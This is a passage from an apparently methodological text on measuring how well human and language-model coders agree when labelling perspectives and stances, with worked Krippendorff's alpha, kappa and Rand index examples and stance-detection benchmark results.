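Finally, coders' own outlooks can affect how they interpret a passage. For *Beyond Blueprints*, a study of how engineers design flood defences, an engineer and a social scientist coded the same interviews. The engineer assigned the theme "Uncertainty" to passages where the social scientist did not see it. In the car example, a coder who lives in the suburbs may read "the centre should belong to the people who live there" as hostility to outsiders, while one who lives in the centre may read it as a plea for quiet streets.

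*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) found a similar pattern in survey answers about AI. Agreement between two people coding the answers was only 0.49 (kappa). The study attributes this to "divergent but stable interpretations" of codes such as "Helpful" and "Friendship & Love".

One way to tell these causes apart is to test stability by having coders label the same texts again a few weeks later. Slips should mostly disappear, because people rarely make the same accidental mistake twice. Any disagreement that remains is probably systematic. The team can then clarify the definition and repeat the test. If two coders still disagree when both can state the rule correctly, the cause is more likely to be the text or their outlook than the codebook.

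### Should coders settle their differences?

Most codebook projects treat disagreement as error and try to remove it. Campbell and colleagues had their coders, a lead researcher and an assistant, discuss each disagreement, which raised agreement from 54% to 96%. The assistant gave way in 69% of the cases they resolved, and the lead researcher in 31%. The assistant may have yielded more often because the lead researcher knew the subject better, but a student may also hesitate to contradict a professor. Campbell and colleagues thought this risk was minor, partly because the assistant held firm in some cases. They also calculated that the lead researcher had been right more often, but they counted the negotiated answer as correct, so whoever won more of the arguments was bound to look more accurate.

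In the *perspectivist* view, some disagreement between coders reflects differences in how people read a text, so a dataset should record each coder's label alongside or instead of a single agreed one. If some readers find a sentence hostile and others don't, a final label of "not hostile" poorly describes how people understand it.

Consensus can also be wrong, and a team that settles every case by majority vote cannot discover a mistake that most of its members share. Liu and colleagues' study of the five models suggests an example. An education expert compared pairs of code sets without knowing their source. For one code, on teaching English language skills, the human coders agreed moderately well (0.48). When only one set in a pair contained this code, the expert endorsed it 61% of the time if a model had assigned it, but only 30% if a person had. The researchers conclude that the human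 coders shared too narrow a reading of the code. The low endorsement of their own uses suggests that they also applied it in the wrong places. The evidence is limited because it comes from one expert, and another might have sided with the human coders. The expert also chose between whole sets of codes instead of judging each code separately.

Adjudication and perspectivist scoring can rank models differently. Suppose five coders check two responses for each of eight reference perspectives. Under adjudication by majority vote, a perspective counts fully if at least three coders find it. A simple perspectivist score instead gives credit in proportion to the number of coders who find it.

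| Response | What the coders find | Coverage by majority vote | Coverage with proportional credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Three of five coders find each of four perspectives | 4/8 = 0.50 | 2.4/8 = 0.30 |
| B | All five find two perspectives, and two of five find each of two more | 2/8 = 0.25 | 2.8/8 = 0.35 |

Response A has twice the coverage of Response B when scored by majority vote, but less than B when scored with proportional credit. A hints at many views, while B clearly states two of them.

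The choice also affects the reference set. If two of five coders read the sentence about the centre belonging to its residents as hostility to outsiders, and no other text suggests that view, a majority vote removes the view from the list. Keeping the minority reading adds a perspective, which lowers the coverage of every response that doesn't express it. But the writer may not have meant the sentence that way, in which case the list contains a view that only the coders supplied.

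Proportional credit also has weaknesses. It counts slips as dissent unless the team corrects them first, and it measures only how the coders read a text, which may differ from how the public would read it if the coders are, say, five research assistants. For most evaluations, it makes sense to correct slips, settle the units, repair unclear definitions and then keep whatever disagreement remains. The team can then report both scores and show which comparisons between models depend on which score is used.

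Reflexive thematic analysis, which the psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke developed, goes further and rejects agreement as a test of quality. Its supporters hold that researchers create themes by interpreting the data rather than finding them there, and that researchers' backgrounds are a resource for this if they reflect on them openly. Two coders may agree simply because they had the same training. *The use of intercoder reliability in qualitative interview data analysis* frames the dispute as whether researchers should find the same themes in a transcript or produce different accounts of it.

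A common reply is that checking agreement has practical benefits even if no reading is the only correct one. *Intercoder Reliability in Qualitative Research* (2020) acknowledges that the practice is controversial but argues that it can make an analysis more systematic and easier to communicate. Some researchers accept the statistics in principle but would limit their use. *Inter-Coder Agreement in Qualitative Coding* warns of an "illusion of rigor" when researchers calculate agreement only to show that members of the same team code alike. Kurasaki's three coders, for instance, reached an average agreement of 0.90, but two of them had conducted interviews and helped to develop the codebook, so the figure is weak evidence that strangers could use it.

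The reflexive position is persuasive for research that aims to offer a new interpretation, but a pluralism score is used to compare models. If an evaluator reports that one model covers five of eight perspectives and another covers four, the comparison is of little use unless someone else can apply the same list and get roughly the same result. A count therefore requires agreement, although agreement does not show that the list is good. Reflexive analysis can still help at the start, when a researcher who knows the subject may notice a view that a more mechanical reading would miss.

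### Codebooks drafted by language models

Language models can now write the codebook as well as apply it. Tamme, Hantel and Schepers (2026), in *Who Writes the Codebook?*, tested how much the result depends on the choice of model. They divided 668 interviews from one organisation into 13,166 units. The interviews covered six themes, such as staff training in AI and employee engagement.

Their audit has eight steps. The researchers fix the texts and units, give every model the same sample, have each model write a codebook, and choose one codebook as a shared reference. Every model then codes all the units several times with its own codebook and with the shared one. Finally, the researchers compare the codebooks and the agreement between coders, measure how evenly the codes are used, and interpret the differences. With eight models and six themes, this produced 48 codebooks and 270 coding runs.

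The codebooks differed greatly in how finely they divided the material. GPT-4.1 wrote 15 codes per theme on average, and DeepSeek v4-pro wrote 25. On workload, Claude Opus 4.8 had five codes, for overall sustainability, working hours, causes of workload, time for recovery, and stress or energy. GPT-4.1 had three, for intensity, setting priorities, and switching between tasks. If these lists served as reference sets, a response that matched one code would cover a fifth of the topic under Claude's list and a third under GPT-4.1's.

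Larger codebooks did not consistently cover more of the material. DeepSeek, with 25 codes, assigned at least one code to 66% of units, while Claude Sonnet 5 reached 75% with 22. The models also differed in how often their codes recorded degrees, such as low, medium and high. For employee engagement, 15 of Claude Haiku 4.5's 16 codes used such a scale, compared with none of DeepSeek's 27. In a codebook of perspectives, recording degrees would affect whether "probably ban cars" and "ban cars" receive different labels.

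The instructions may explain part of the variation. The models had to use as few codes as possible but also prefer specific codes to broad ones, and they could reasonably balance these demands differently. Each model also wrote only one codebook per theme, so some differences may be chance variation that would appear if the same model tried again. Individual models applied their own codebooks consistently, with agreement between repeated runs of 0.76 to 0.92, but this is not evidence that the categories are good. Tamme and colleagues had no human codebook for comparison and do not say which model's codebooks were best.

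Some systems also automate the revisions. *Development and Benchmarking of a Blended Human-AI Qualitative Research Assistant* (2025) describes a series of language models that combine draft codebooks, remove codes without enough supporting excerpts, merge redundant codes and split broad ones. To judge well whether two codes are redundant, such a model must be told what the evaluation will score.

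Liu, Sun and colleagues kept people in charge of these decisions. They drew on a corpus of 45,000 messages between school staff and an AI tool, mostly divided into sets of three: a request, the AI's reply and the follow-up. Claude 3 Sonnet first suggested labels for 256 sets, and two researchers checked them. The team then extended the process to 9,352 sets, grouped the model's labels and wrote a draft codebook. Claude 3.5 Haiku applied the draft to another 11,539 sets and could choose "Other" if no code fitted. People read all the "Other" answers and added codes for settings such as homeschooling and after-school programmes.

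This produced 67 codes. Three trained people then applied them to 2,560 new messages and found five topics the codes did not cover: culturally responsive teaching, foreign-language teaching, classroom management, school and community events, and school district finance. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that careful human coding finds things that running a model on more text does not. The evidence is weaker than it looks because the human coders read later messages, from June 2025 to June 2026, when teachers' use of AI had changed, and because the two models date from 2024. A fairer test would be to give a current model the same later messages and see whether it proposes the same five codes.

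People and models can also draft lists of themes separately and then combine them. For *Beyond the Townhall* (2026), a study of public participation in urban planning, a language model suggested its own themes, and the researchers merged the relevant ones into the codebook. Two models then coded the texts, a third settled their disagreements, and two of the researchers reviewed the results. The researchers treat low agreement as a way to find and repair badly defined categories. But the reviewers saw the models' labels as they worked, so they may have accepted some they would not have chosen themselves.

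## What does Krippendorff's alpha measure, and how do the categories affect it?

The simplest measure of agreement between two coders is the percentage of units that they code the same way. But coders who choose codes at random also agree some of the time, and more often when there are fewer codes. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, point out that random coders agree on half of the units if there are two equally likely codes, and on a third if there are three. A codebook of stances may therefore have a higher percentage than a codebook of reasons only because it has fewer codes.

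Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance agreement by comparing the coders' disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. Klaus Krippendorff, a communication scholar, developed it for content analysis, the systematic coding of material such as news reports.

### Observed and expected disagreement

The definition is

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where *D<sub>o</sub>* is the observed disagreement and *D<sub>e</sub>* is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 if the coders agree perfectly and 0 if they agree only as often as chance would produce. It is negative if they do worse than chance.

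Suppose two coders apply the five themes from the car question to ten sentences.

| Sentence | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder 1 | Pollution | Pollution | Pollution | Street life | Street life | Trade | Trade | Access | Access | Condition |
| Coder 2 | Pollution | Pollution | Street life | Street life | Pollution | Trade | Access | Access | Trade | Condition |

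They agree on six sentences. The next step is to enter the labels in a *coincidence matrix*, which counts how often each pair of labels occurs within a unit, here a sentence (Krippendorff, 2011, *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*). Each pair goes in twice, once in each order, because the order of the coders shouldn't matter. Sentence 3 adds one to the pollution/street life cell and one to the street life/pollution cell. Sentence 1 adds two to the pollution/pollution cell.

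| | Pollution | Street life | Trade | Access | Condition | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Street life | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Trade | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Access | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Condition | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 20 |

The cells off the diagonal add up to 8 of 20, so *D<sub>o</sub>* is 0.40. *D<sub>e</sub>* is the probability that two of the 20 labels, drawn at random without putting the first one back, don't match. There are 20 × 19 = 380 ordered ways to draw two labels, and the labels match in 6×5 + 4×3 + 4×3 + 4×3 + 2×1 = 68 of them. The other 312 are mismatches, so *D<sub>e</sub>* is 312/380, or 0.821. Alpha is then 1 − 0.40/0.821 = 0.51, which means the coders disagreed about half as often as expected by chance.

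### More coders and missing labels

With more than two coders, the matrix counts every pair of labels within a unit. If *m* coders label a unit, there are *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs, and each counts as 1/(*m* − 1), so the unit adds one to the matrix total for each label it received. For example, if two coders label a sentence "pollution" and a third labels it "street life", each of the six ordered pairs counts as a half. Together they add 1 to the cell that pairs pollution with itself and 1 to each of the two cells that pair pollution with street life.

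The same rule deals with missing labels, since *m* can vary from unit to unit. A unit with only one label drops out because there is nothing to compare it with. In one of Krippendorff's examples, four coders label 12 units, but 7 of the 48 possible labels are missing and one unit has a single label. Dropping that unit leaves 40 labels, which give an alpha of 0.743.

A label should be missing only if the coder never judged the unit. A coder who reads a sentence and finds no perspective in it should give it a separate "no perspective" code, because the calculation leaves out blanks and would omit the disagreement with any coder who did find one.

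### How bad is each disagreement?

The calculation so far treats all disagreements as equally serious. More generally, alpha gives each pair of codes *c* and *k* a distance *d<sub>ck</sub>*, which is zero if the codes are identical. If *o<sub>ck</sub>* is the number in a cell of the coincidence matrix, *n<sub>c</sub>* is a row total and *n* is the total number of labels, then

$$D_o = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{c}\sum_{k} o_{ck}\,d_{ck} \qquad\qquad D_e = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{c}\sum_{k} n_c\,n_k\,d_{ck}$$

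The *nominal* distance, which the car example used, is 1 for any two different codes. An *ordinal* distance suits codes with a natural order, such as oppose, mildly oppose, mildly support and support. To find it, add up the labels at both ranks and every rank between them, subtract half of the labels at the two end ranks, and square the result:

$$d_{ck} = \left(\sum_{g=c}^{k} n_g - \frac{n_c + n_k}{2}\right)^2$$

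The choice of distance can change alpha considerably. In an example from *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007), five people rated 40 newspaper articles on whether a political challenger seemed a sure loser, somewhat competitive, competitive or a likely winner. Alpha was 0.76 with the ordinal distance but 0.48 with the nominal one, because most disagreements were between adjacent categories. An ordinal distance would also have allowed agreement on PERSPECTRUM to be measured without first merging mild support with full support.

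Units that express several perspectives need a distance between *sets* of codes. As Liu and colleagues note about their codebook for school staff, standard coefficients treat a partial overlap between two coders' sets as complete disagreement. The Jaccard distance instead measures how much of the combined set the coders do not have in common:

$$d_J(A,B) = 1 - \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

MASI (Measuring Agreement on Set-valued Items) also depends on how the sets are related. Artstein and Poesio define it as the Jaccard distance multiplied by a second factor, which is 0 if the sets are identical, 1/3 if one contains the other, 2/3 if they overlap but neither contains the other, and 1 if they have nothing in common.

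| Coder 1 | Coder 2 | Nominal | Jaccard | MASI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S6 | S6, S7 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| S5, S6 | S6, S7 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| S5 | S6, S7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Some software multiplies the corresponding similarities and subtracts the product from 1. This gives 0.67 instead of 0.17 for the first pair, so anyone who reports MASI should state which formula they used.

MASI penalizes disagreement lightly when one coder applies all of the other's codes and adds more. That makes sense if the extra codes are harmless, but it is less suitable for counting perspectives. MASI gives a smaller distance to the first pair, whose coders disagree about whether the text contains one perspective or two, than to the second, whose coders agree that it contains two. Jaccard ranks the pairs in the same order but penalizes the missing perspective more heavily than MASI does.

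Coders may also disagree about where a unit begins and ends. Krippendorff's alpha for unitising (α<sub>U</sub>) measures this disagreement using lengths of text. Artstein and Poesio describe the distance between two overlapping passages as the sum of the squared lengths of the parts that do not overlap. If one coder's passage starts three words earlier and the other's ends two words later, the distance is 3² + 2² = 13. If one coder marks ten words and the other marks nothing there, the distance is 10² = 100. Slightly different boundaries therefore add far less to the distance than a missed passage.

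*Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti* describes a later version of Krippendorff's alpha that separates agreement on which text is relevant from agreement on how to code it. For perspective counts, this would show whether coders overlook views or find the same ones and label them differently.

### Why not use Cohen's kappa?

Cohen's kappa also corrects for chance. If *A<sub>o</sub>* is the observed agreement and *A<sub>e</sub>* the agreement expected by chance, then

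$$\kappa = \frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e}$$

Kappa calculates chance agreement from how often each coder used each code, while alpha pools the labels of all coders. Kappa's original form also handles only two coders and treats all disagreements as equal.

Hayes and Krippendorff's main objection to kappa is that it rewards systematic disagreement. Suppose two coders label ten sentences, agree that four are for a ban and two are against it, and disagree about the other four. If Coder 1 labels all four disputed sentences "for", kappa is 0.29. If each coder labels two of them "for", kappa is 0.17. Alpha is 0.21 in both cases. Kappa is higher in the first case because Coder 1 consistently leans towards "for", a bias that a codebook should prevent.

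Artstein and Poesio defend kappa for a different purpose, which is judging how far agreement between particular coders supports their labels. If an optimistic and a pessimistic analyst both recommend buying a share, their agreement is better evidence than agreement between two optimists. In the same way, a reading of "the centre should belong to the people who live there" is more credible if a coder from the suburbs and one from the centre both choose it. Artstein and Poesio recommend a measure that pools the coders' labels, such as alpha, for testing whether other coders could reproduce them. In practice, the difference between the two measures is usually small and shrinks as the number of coders grows.

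### Merging codes can raise or lower alpha

In the ten-sentence example, all four disagreements are between themes on the same side. The coders confuse pollution with street life and trade with access. If the evaluator merges the themes by stance, both coders label five sentences as for a ban, four as against and one as conditional. They agree on every sentence, so alpha rises from 0.51 to 1.

Now suppose two other coders label ten comments from a cycling forum, where almost everyone wants a ban. Their codebook has three codes for reasons to support a ban (air, safety and quiet) and one for any objection (against).

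| Comment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder 1 | Air | Air | Air | Safety | Safety | Safety | Quiet | Quiet | Quiet | Against |
| Coder 2 | Against | Air | Air | Safety | Safety | Safety | Quiet | Quiet | Quiet | Quiet |

They disagree on comments 1 and 10, so *D<sub>o</sub>* is 0.20. The 20 labels are 5 for air, 6 for safety, 7 for quiet and 2 for against. Of the 380 ordered pairs of labels, 5×4 + 6×5 + 7×6 + 2×1 = 94 match. *D<sub>e</sub>* is therefore 286/380, or 0.753, and alpha is 1 − 0.20/0.753 = 0.73.

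Merging the three reasons leaves 18 labels for a ban and 2 against. The coders still disagree on the same two comments, so *D<sub>o</sub>* remains 0.20. But of the 380 pairs, 18×17 + 2×1 = 308 now match, so *D<sub>e</sub>* falls to 72/380, or 0.189. Alpha is 1 − 0.20/0.189 = −0.06.

| Labels | Percent agreement | Kappa | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten sentences, by theme | 60% | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Ten sentences, by stance | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
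| Cycling forum, by reason | 80% | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Cycling forum, by stance | 80% | −0.11 | −0.06 |

Merging codes can reduce both the observed and the expected disagreement. Alpha rises if the observed disagreement shrinks by a larger percentage than the expected disagreement, and falls if it shrinks by a smaller one. For the ten sentences, merging removed all of the observed disagreement and 26% of the expected disagreement. For the forum, it removed none of the observed disagreement and 75% of the expected disagreement.

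Merging categories can raise agreement considerably. Artstein and Poesio report that, in one study, merging dictionary senses of nouns raised a measure similar to alpha from around 0.45 to 0.86. They caution that merging categories afterwards is not the same as running the study with fewer categories. Coders who only have to choose a stance may read a sentence differently from coders who are looking for a reason.

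A distance function can give partial credit when coders choose different codes on the same side, but someone has to decide how much. If two codes on the same side are half as far apart as codes on different sides, alpha is 0.72 for the ten sentences and 0.58 for the forum. As the distance between same-side codes shrinks from 1 to 0, alpha steadily rises from 0.51 to 1 for the ten sentences and falls from 0.73 to −0.06 for the forum.

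So an evaluator cannot choose the granularity by alpha alone. Picking whichever level gave the highest alpha would mean counting stances in the ten sentences and reasons in the forum, even if the purpose were the same in both cases. Once the evaluator has chosen a level that suits the purpose, alpha can show whether coders can apply the codes. Publishing the coincidence matrix also helps, because readers can merge its rows and columns to see how alpha would change.

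### When almost everything has the same code

The forum result illustrates a common objection to chance correction, which statisticians call the prevalence problem. A negative score looks absurd when two coders agree on 80% of comments. Artstein and Poesio give a starker case in which 95% of units belong to one category. Coders who assign labels at random in those proportions would agree on 90.5% of units, so an observed agreement of 90% is worse than chance, even though most of the labels may be correct.

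Their reply is that a coder could achieve the same accuracy without reading anything, simply by choosing the common code. Reliability requires the ability to tell the codes apart, and when one code is rare, the test is whether coders agree on where it applies. They show this with a formula for two coders who use the rare code equally often. If δ is the share of units that both coders give the rare code, and ε is half the share on which they disagree, then

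$$\kappa = \frac{\delta}{\delta + \varepsilon} - \frac{\varepsilon}{1 - (\delta + \varepsilon)}$$

When both shares are small, the second fraction is close to zero, so kappa is roughly the first fraction, which is the proportion of one coder's rare labels that the other coder confirms. In the forum, each coder found one objection, but in different comments, so δ = 0, ε = 0.1 and kappa is −0.11.

This reply is convincing for pluralism scores because a rare perspective is often the one an evaluator most wants to detect. If coders agree on nine out of ten supportive comments but never on an objection, their labels can't show whether a response includes an objection.

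However, alpha can change a lot when it depends on so few labels. If the forum coders read an eleventh comment and both labelled it "against", alpha would rise from −0.06 to 0.42. Artstein and Poesio report that Krippendorff recommends choosing a sample in which every category is common enough to produce at least five agreements by chance. An evaluator can do this by adding comments that probably contain objections, but alpha will then describe that sample and not the forum as a whole.

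Another option is to correct for chance differently. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a proposal to use Gwet's AC1 when categories are unbalanced. With two codes, AC1 sets chance agreement at 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of labels with one of the codes, so chance agreement is low when one code dominates. The forum's stance labels have an AC1 of 0.76, which reflects how often the coders agree overall but hides that they did not agree on any objection.

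### How high should alpha be?

ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, a guide for users of a text-coding program, lists Krippendorff's 2019 recommendations. Researchers should aim for an alpha of 1, treat codes as reliable in most cases if alpha is at least 0.800, and reject data with an alpha below 0.667. By convention, values between 0.667 and 0.800 support only tentative conclusions.

These cut-offs are rules of thumb. Artstein and Poesio trace how researchers on language technology adopted them in the 1990s, although Krippendorff had described the lower boundary as "highly tentative and cautious". He later called even 0.800 "a pretty low standard". Many medical researchers use a more generous scale, on which anything from 0.6 to 0.8 counts as substantial agreement, so they would accept a value of 0.65 that language technology researchers would reject.

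The cut-offs are even harder to apply when the distance function varies. In a study of what the word "that" referred to in recorded dialogues, Artstein and Poesio obtained values from 0.122 to 0.998 for the same annotations, depending on how they measured the distance between two answers. They consider 0.8 a good threshold if there has to be one, but doubt that a single threshold suits every purpose. It makes more sense to base the threshold on the consequences of an error. More disagreement is acceptable in a rough survey of the arguments in a debate than in a ranking that a government uses to choose which model to buy.

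A single alpha value also doesn't show the uncertainty that comes from coding only a sample. Hayes and Krippendorff estimate this uncertainty by *bootstrapping*, which means recalculating alpha for thousands of random resamples of the data. For the 40 newspaper articles, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.71 to 0.81. The true value had about a 1% chance of being below 0.70 and a 95% chance of being below 0.80.

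Small samples leave much more uncertainty. In Krippendorff's example with 12 units, the four coders each gave one unit a different label. *Toward improved inference for Krippendorff's Alpha agreement coefficient* (2022) reports that removing this unit raises alpha from 0.743 to 0.857 and narrows the interval from 0.459–1.000 to 0.679–1.000.

Cut-offs can also encourage evaluators to merge codes just to raise alpha. The five themes for the ten sentences had an alpha of 0.51, which is too low even for tentative conclusions. Merging only pollution and street life raises it to 0.71, and merging only trade and access raises it to 0.73, so either merge is enough. But the first leaves one item for a ban and two against it, while the second leaves two for and one against. An evaluator could therefore meet the cut-off while tilting the reference set towards either side.

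### When coders make their own groups

Alpha requires all coders to use the same codes, because the rows and columns of the coincidence matrix must refer to the same things. If one coder writes "asthma" and another writes "public health", the matrix cannot show whether they mean the same perspective. This happens in open coding and when several language models each write their own codebook.

The *adjusted Rand index* avoids the problem by ignoring the names of the groups. It takes every pair of items and checks whether each coder put the two items together. Let *P* be the total number of pairs, *A* the number that Coder 1 put together, *B* the number that Coder 2 put together, and *T* the number that both put together. Then

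$$\text{ARI} = \frac{T - AB/P}{\tfrac{1}{2}(A + B) - AB/P}$$

The term *AB/P* is the number of pairs that both coders would put together by chance, given the sizes of their groups. The index is 1 if the groupings are identical and 0 on average if they are unrelated.

Suppose Coder 1 sorts the eight statements about cars by stance and Coder 2 sorts them by theme. Of the 28 possible pairs of statements, Coder 1 puts nine together: six among the four statements for a ban and three among the three statements against it. Coder 2 puts three together (S1 with S2, S3 with S4, and S6 with S7), all of which Coder 1 also puts together. The number of shared pairs expected by chance is 9 × 3/28 = 0.96, so the index is (3 − 0.96)/(6 − 0.96) = 0.40.

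This is a low score for two coders who do not contradict each other, since Coder 2 has only divided Coder 1's groups more finely. A third coder also makes five groups, but puts S7 (commuters without public transport) with S8 (a ban only once public transport is good enough) and leaves S6 on its own. Coders 2 and 3 each put three pairs together, and two of those pairs are the same, which gives an index of (2 − 0.32)/(3 − 0.32) = 0.63. Their index is higher even though they disagree about where S7 belongs. A low index can therefore mean that coders see different perspectives or that they see the same ones at different levels of detail, and the only way to tell is to look at the groups.

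This affects how to read *LLMs for Survey Text Analysis* (Bergmann, Gheorghiu and colleagues, 2026), in which people and GPT-5.4 each developed codes for doctoral students' survey answers and then grouped the codes into themes. The index between people and the model was 0.61 for the codes. The researchers consider this close to the "typical human consistency" of 0.68, but that figure compares each person's codes with the same person's broader themes, so it doesn't measure how well two people agree. Someone who grouped the codes with complete consistency could still score well below 1, as the example with stances and themes shows.

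### Reliable codes can still be wrong

*Reliability* is the extent to which repeating the coding gives the same results. *Validity* is the extent to which the codes capture what they are supposed to capture. Two of Krippendorff's kinds of reliability are relevant here. *Stability* means that one coder gets the same results again, and *replicability* means that other coders do too. He also lists *accuracy*, which is agreement with a trusted standard and provides stronger evidence than replicability. But such standards are rarely available, and for perspectives there may be none that everyone would accept.

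If both coders label every sentence that mentions a bus as "commuters", they will agree on "Have you ever tried to get a wheelchair onto the number 9 bus?" but both will miss the objection about disabled access. Marston and colleagues warn of the same problem with language models, which can match human labels by using keywords and then fail on texts where the keywords mislead. Agreement between repeated runs of one model shows only that its labels are stable, and agreement between two models may come from similar training.

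How researchers collect labels can also make agreement look better than it is. Krippendorff wants coders to be easily replaceable and to work independently, using only written instructions. Agreement that coders reach through discussion, as in Campbell and colleagues' study, therefore does not show how well new coders would agree.

Low reliability does not always ruin a comparison, either. Artstein and Poesio describe simulations by Dennis Reidsma and Jean Carletta in which machine-learning systems learned well from very noisy labels when the disagreements had no pattern, but did worse with more reliable labels when the disagreements were systematic. Something similar should hold for average coverage. Random slips by coders across hundreds of questions will affect all models about equally. But if one coder gives credit for vague hints of a view and happens to judge most of one model's responses,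 that model will gain an advantage that more questions won't remove. Alpha can be the same in both situations, so evaluators should assign responses to coders at random and hide which model wrote them.

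## What does stance detection count, and what does it miss?

Stance detection labels a text as for a target, against it or neither, where the target may be a person, a policy or a claim. Its codebook is one of the simplest, with at most two or three perspectives per target, however many reasons people give.

Stance differs from *sentiment*, which is whether a text uses positive or negative language. "It's a disgrace that cars still fill the market square" uses negative language but supports a ban on cars. *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets* (Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko, 2016) quotes a tweet that calls Jeb Bush the only sane Republican candidate. Its language is positive, but it counts as opposing the target, Donald Trump.

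One test of how well sentiment alone predicts stance used 4,163 tweets on five targets, which crowd workers had labeled for both. A hypothetical program that knew the sentiment of every test tweet and the best rule for converting it into a stance on each target scored 57.2 out of 100 (the average of the F1 scores for "for" and "against"). Always guessing the most common stance on each target scored 65.2. When each target counts equally, sentiment beats guessing by 53.1 to 40.1, but its score is still only slightly above half of the maximum.

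### From trained classifiers to prompted models

Nineteen teams used these tweets in SemEval-2016 Task 6, the first competition to detect stance in tweets. They trained classifiers on 2,914 labelled tweets and tested them on 1,249 others about the same targets: atheism, climate change, feminism, Hillary Clinton and legal abortion. The winning neural networks scored 67.8, only slightly better than always guessing the most common stance on each target. Mohammad and colleagues reached 69.0 with a simpler program that learned which words and letter sequences went with each stance.

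This program needed a separate model for each target, so it couldn't be used on a question without labelled texts. Researchers therefore tried to transfer what a classifier had learned to related targets, and later to targets absent from its training data. Large language models can classify stance without labelled examples if the instructions define the labels.

In *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?*, Li, Ning and colleagues (2026) tested five models in this way. One, Jev, is a specialised model that chooses from a fixed set of options. They used VAST, a collection of English texts, and ZS-CSD, a collection of Chinese conversations in which the model labels the last message. They also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on labelled examples from each collection. The scores are *macro-F1*, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels. The last two columns count errors on the 2,584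 test conversations.

| Model | VAST | ZS-CSD | "For" confused with "against" | Errors involving "neutral" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 78.1 | 73.6 | 35 | 620 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.5 | 72.4 | 101 | 609 |
| Jev | 77.9 | 58.4 | 373 | 702 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 74.0 | 56.9 | 275 | 803 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 73.8 | 53.2 | 462 | 711 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained | 79.9 | 60.9 | – | – |

The small trained model did best on VAST, perhaps because it learned from the examples what is labelled neutral in that collection. On the conversations, GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 were well ahead. The best system in the 2025 paper that introduced these conversations had scored only 43.8. The four general-purpose models ran with reasoning switched off, so their scores may understate what they can do.

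GPT-5.6 rarely mislabeled support as opposition. About 95% of its errors on the conversations involved the "neutral" label, so most were about whether a message took a side.

### Implied targets, sarcasm and conditions

Many texts don't name their target. In the 2016 data, 67% of the tweets about legal abortion did not mention abortion, "pro-life" or "pro-choice", and readers had to infer the stance from remarks about babies or women's rights. Texts about something other than the target are even harder to classify. Mohammad and colleagues' classifier scored 75.0 on tweets that expressed an opinion about the target, but 43.0 on tweets about something else, such as a rival candidate.

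In a conversation, the stance may also depend on an earlier message. "Exactly!" can support or oppose a ban, depending on the message it answers. Li and colleagues suspect that Jev has trouble tracking who is replying to what. Long conversations don't seem to be the main problem, since Jev trailed GPT-5.6 by 22.7 points on two-message conversations and by 14.2 on those with six or more messages.

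Sarcasm reverses the literal meaning. "Great idea, let's close every shop in town" appears to praise a ban, but the writer opposes it. Mohammad and colleagues gave sarcasm and ridicule a separate option when they collected sentiment labels, because a writer can enjoy mocking something and still be hostile to it.

Conditional positions pose a different problem because the usual labels don't cover them. S8's author accepts a ban on cars only once public transport is good enough. *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?* (2025), a study of GPT-3.5 and other older models, used instructions that allowed only "favor" or "against", which would force S8 onto one side. Li and colleagues' instructions also allowed "neutral", but only for texts that are unrelated, purely informative, too ambiguous or without a discernible stance. S8 fits none of these descriptions, because its author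 has a clear view.

A finer scale can record hedged positions, but they are still difficult to code. In *LLM-Assisted Stance Detection in Scientific Discourse* (2026), three language models placed 6,858 quotations on a seven-step scale. Their alpha was 0.762, and their ratings were identical or one step apart in 88.4% of pairwise comparisons. Agreement was weakest in the middle of the scale, where the passages were hedged or ambiguous.

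### Two meanings of "neither"

The people who labelled the 2016 tweets could choose between "neutral" and "no clue about the stance". They marked fewer than 1% of tweets as neutral, so Mohammad and colleagues merged the two options into "neither". Merging them does little harm with tweets, but language models often write balanced answers. A response that sets out both sides of the car question could get the same label as one about the history of the tram, which covers neither side. An evaluator can avoid this by labelling each sentence separately or by adding a label for "both".

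Some scores hide mistakes with the "none" label. The 2016 competition averaged F1 over "for" and "against" only, and a more recent one, *StanceEval 2026* (2026), ranks its entries the same way. Among the organisers' own test systems in its first track, Qwen 2.5 had the highest two-label average, 0.737. A different model had the highest three-label average, 0.571. Qwen 2.5 cannot have scored above 0.571 on all three labels, so its F1 for "none" was at most 3 × 0.571 − 2 × 0.737 = 0.24.

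The difficulty of the "neutral" label also depends on the collection. For GPT-5.6, it was the easiest label on VAST (F1 of 82.1) and the hardest on the conversations (58.7). This may be because the collections contain different mixtures of irrelevant texts, which are easy to recognise, and vague or balanced ones, which are not.

### How well do people agree on stance?

At least eight people labelled each tweet collected for the 2016 competition, and on average 73.1% of them chose the most common label. Mohammad and colleagues then set aside the 28% of tweets on which fewer than 60% of labellers agreed, which raised the average to 81.9%. The competition therefore tested programs only on tweets whose stance was fairly clear to people.

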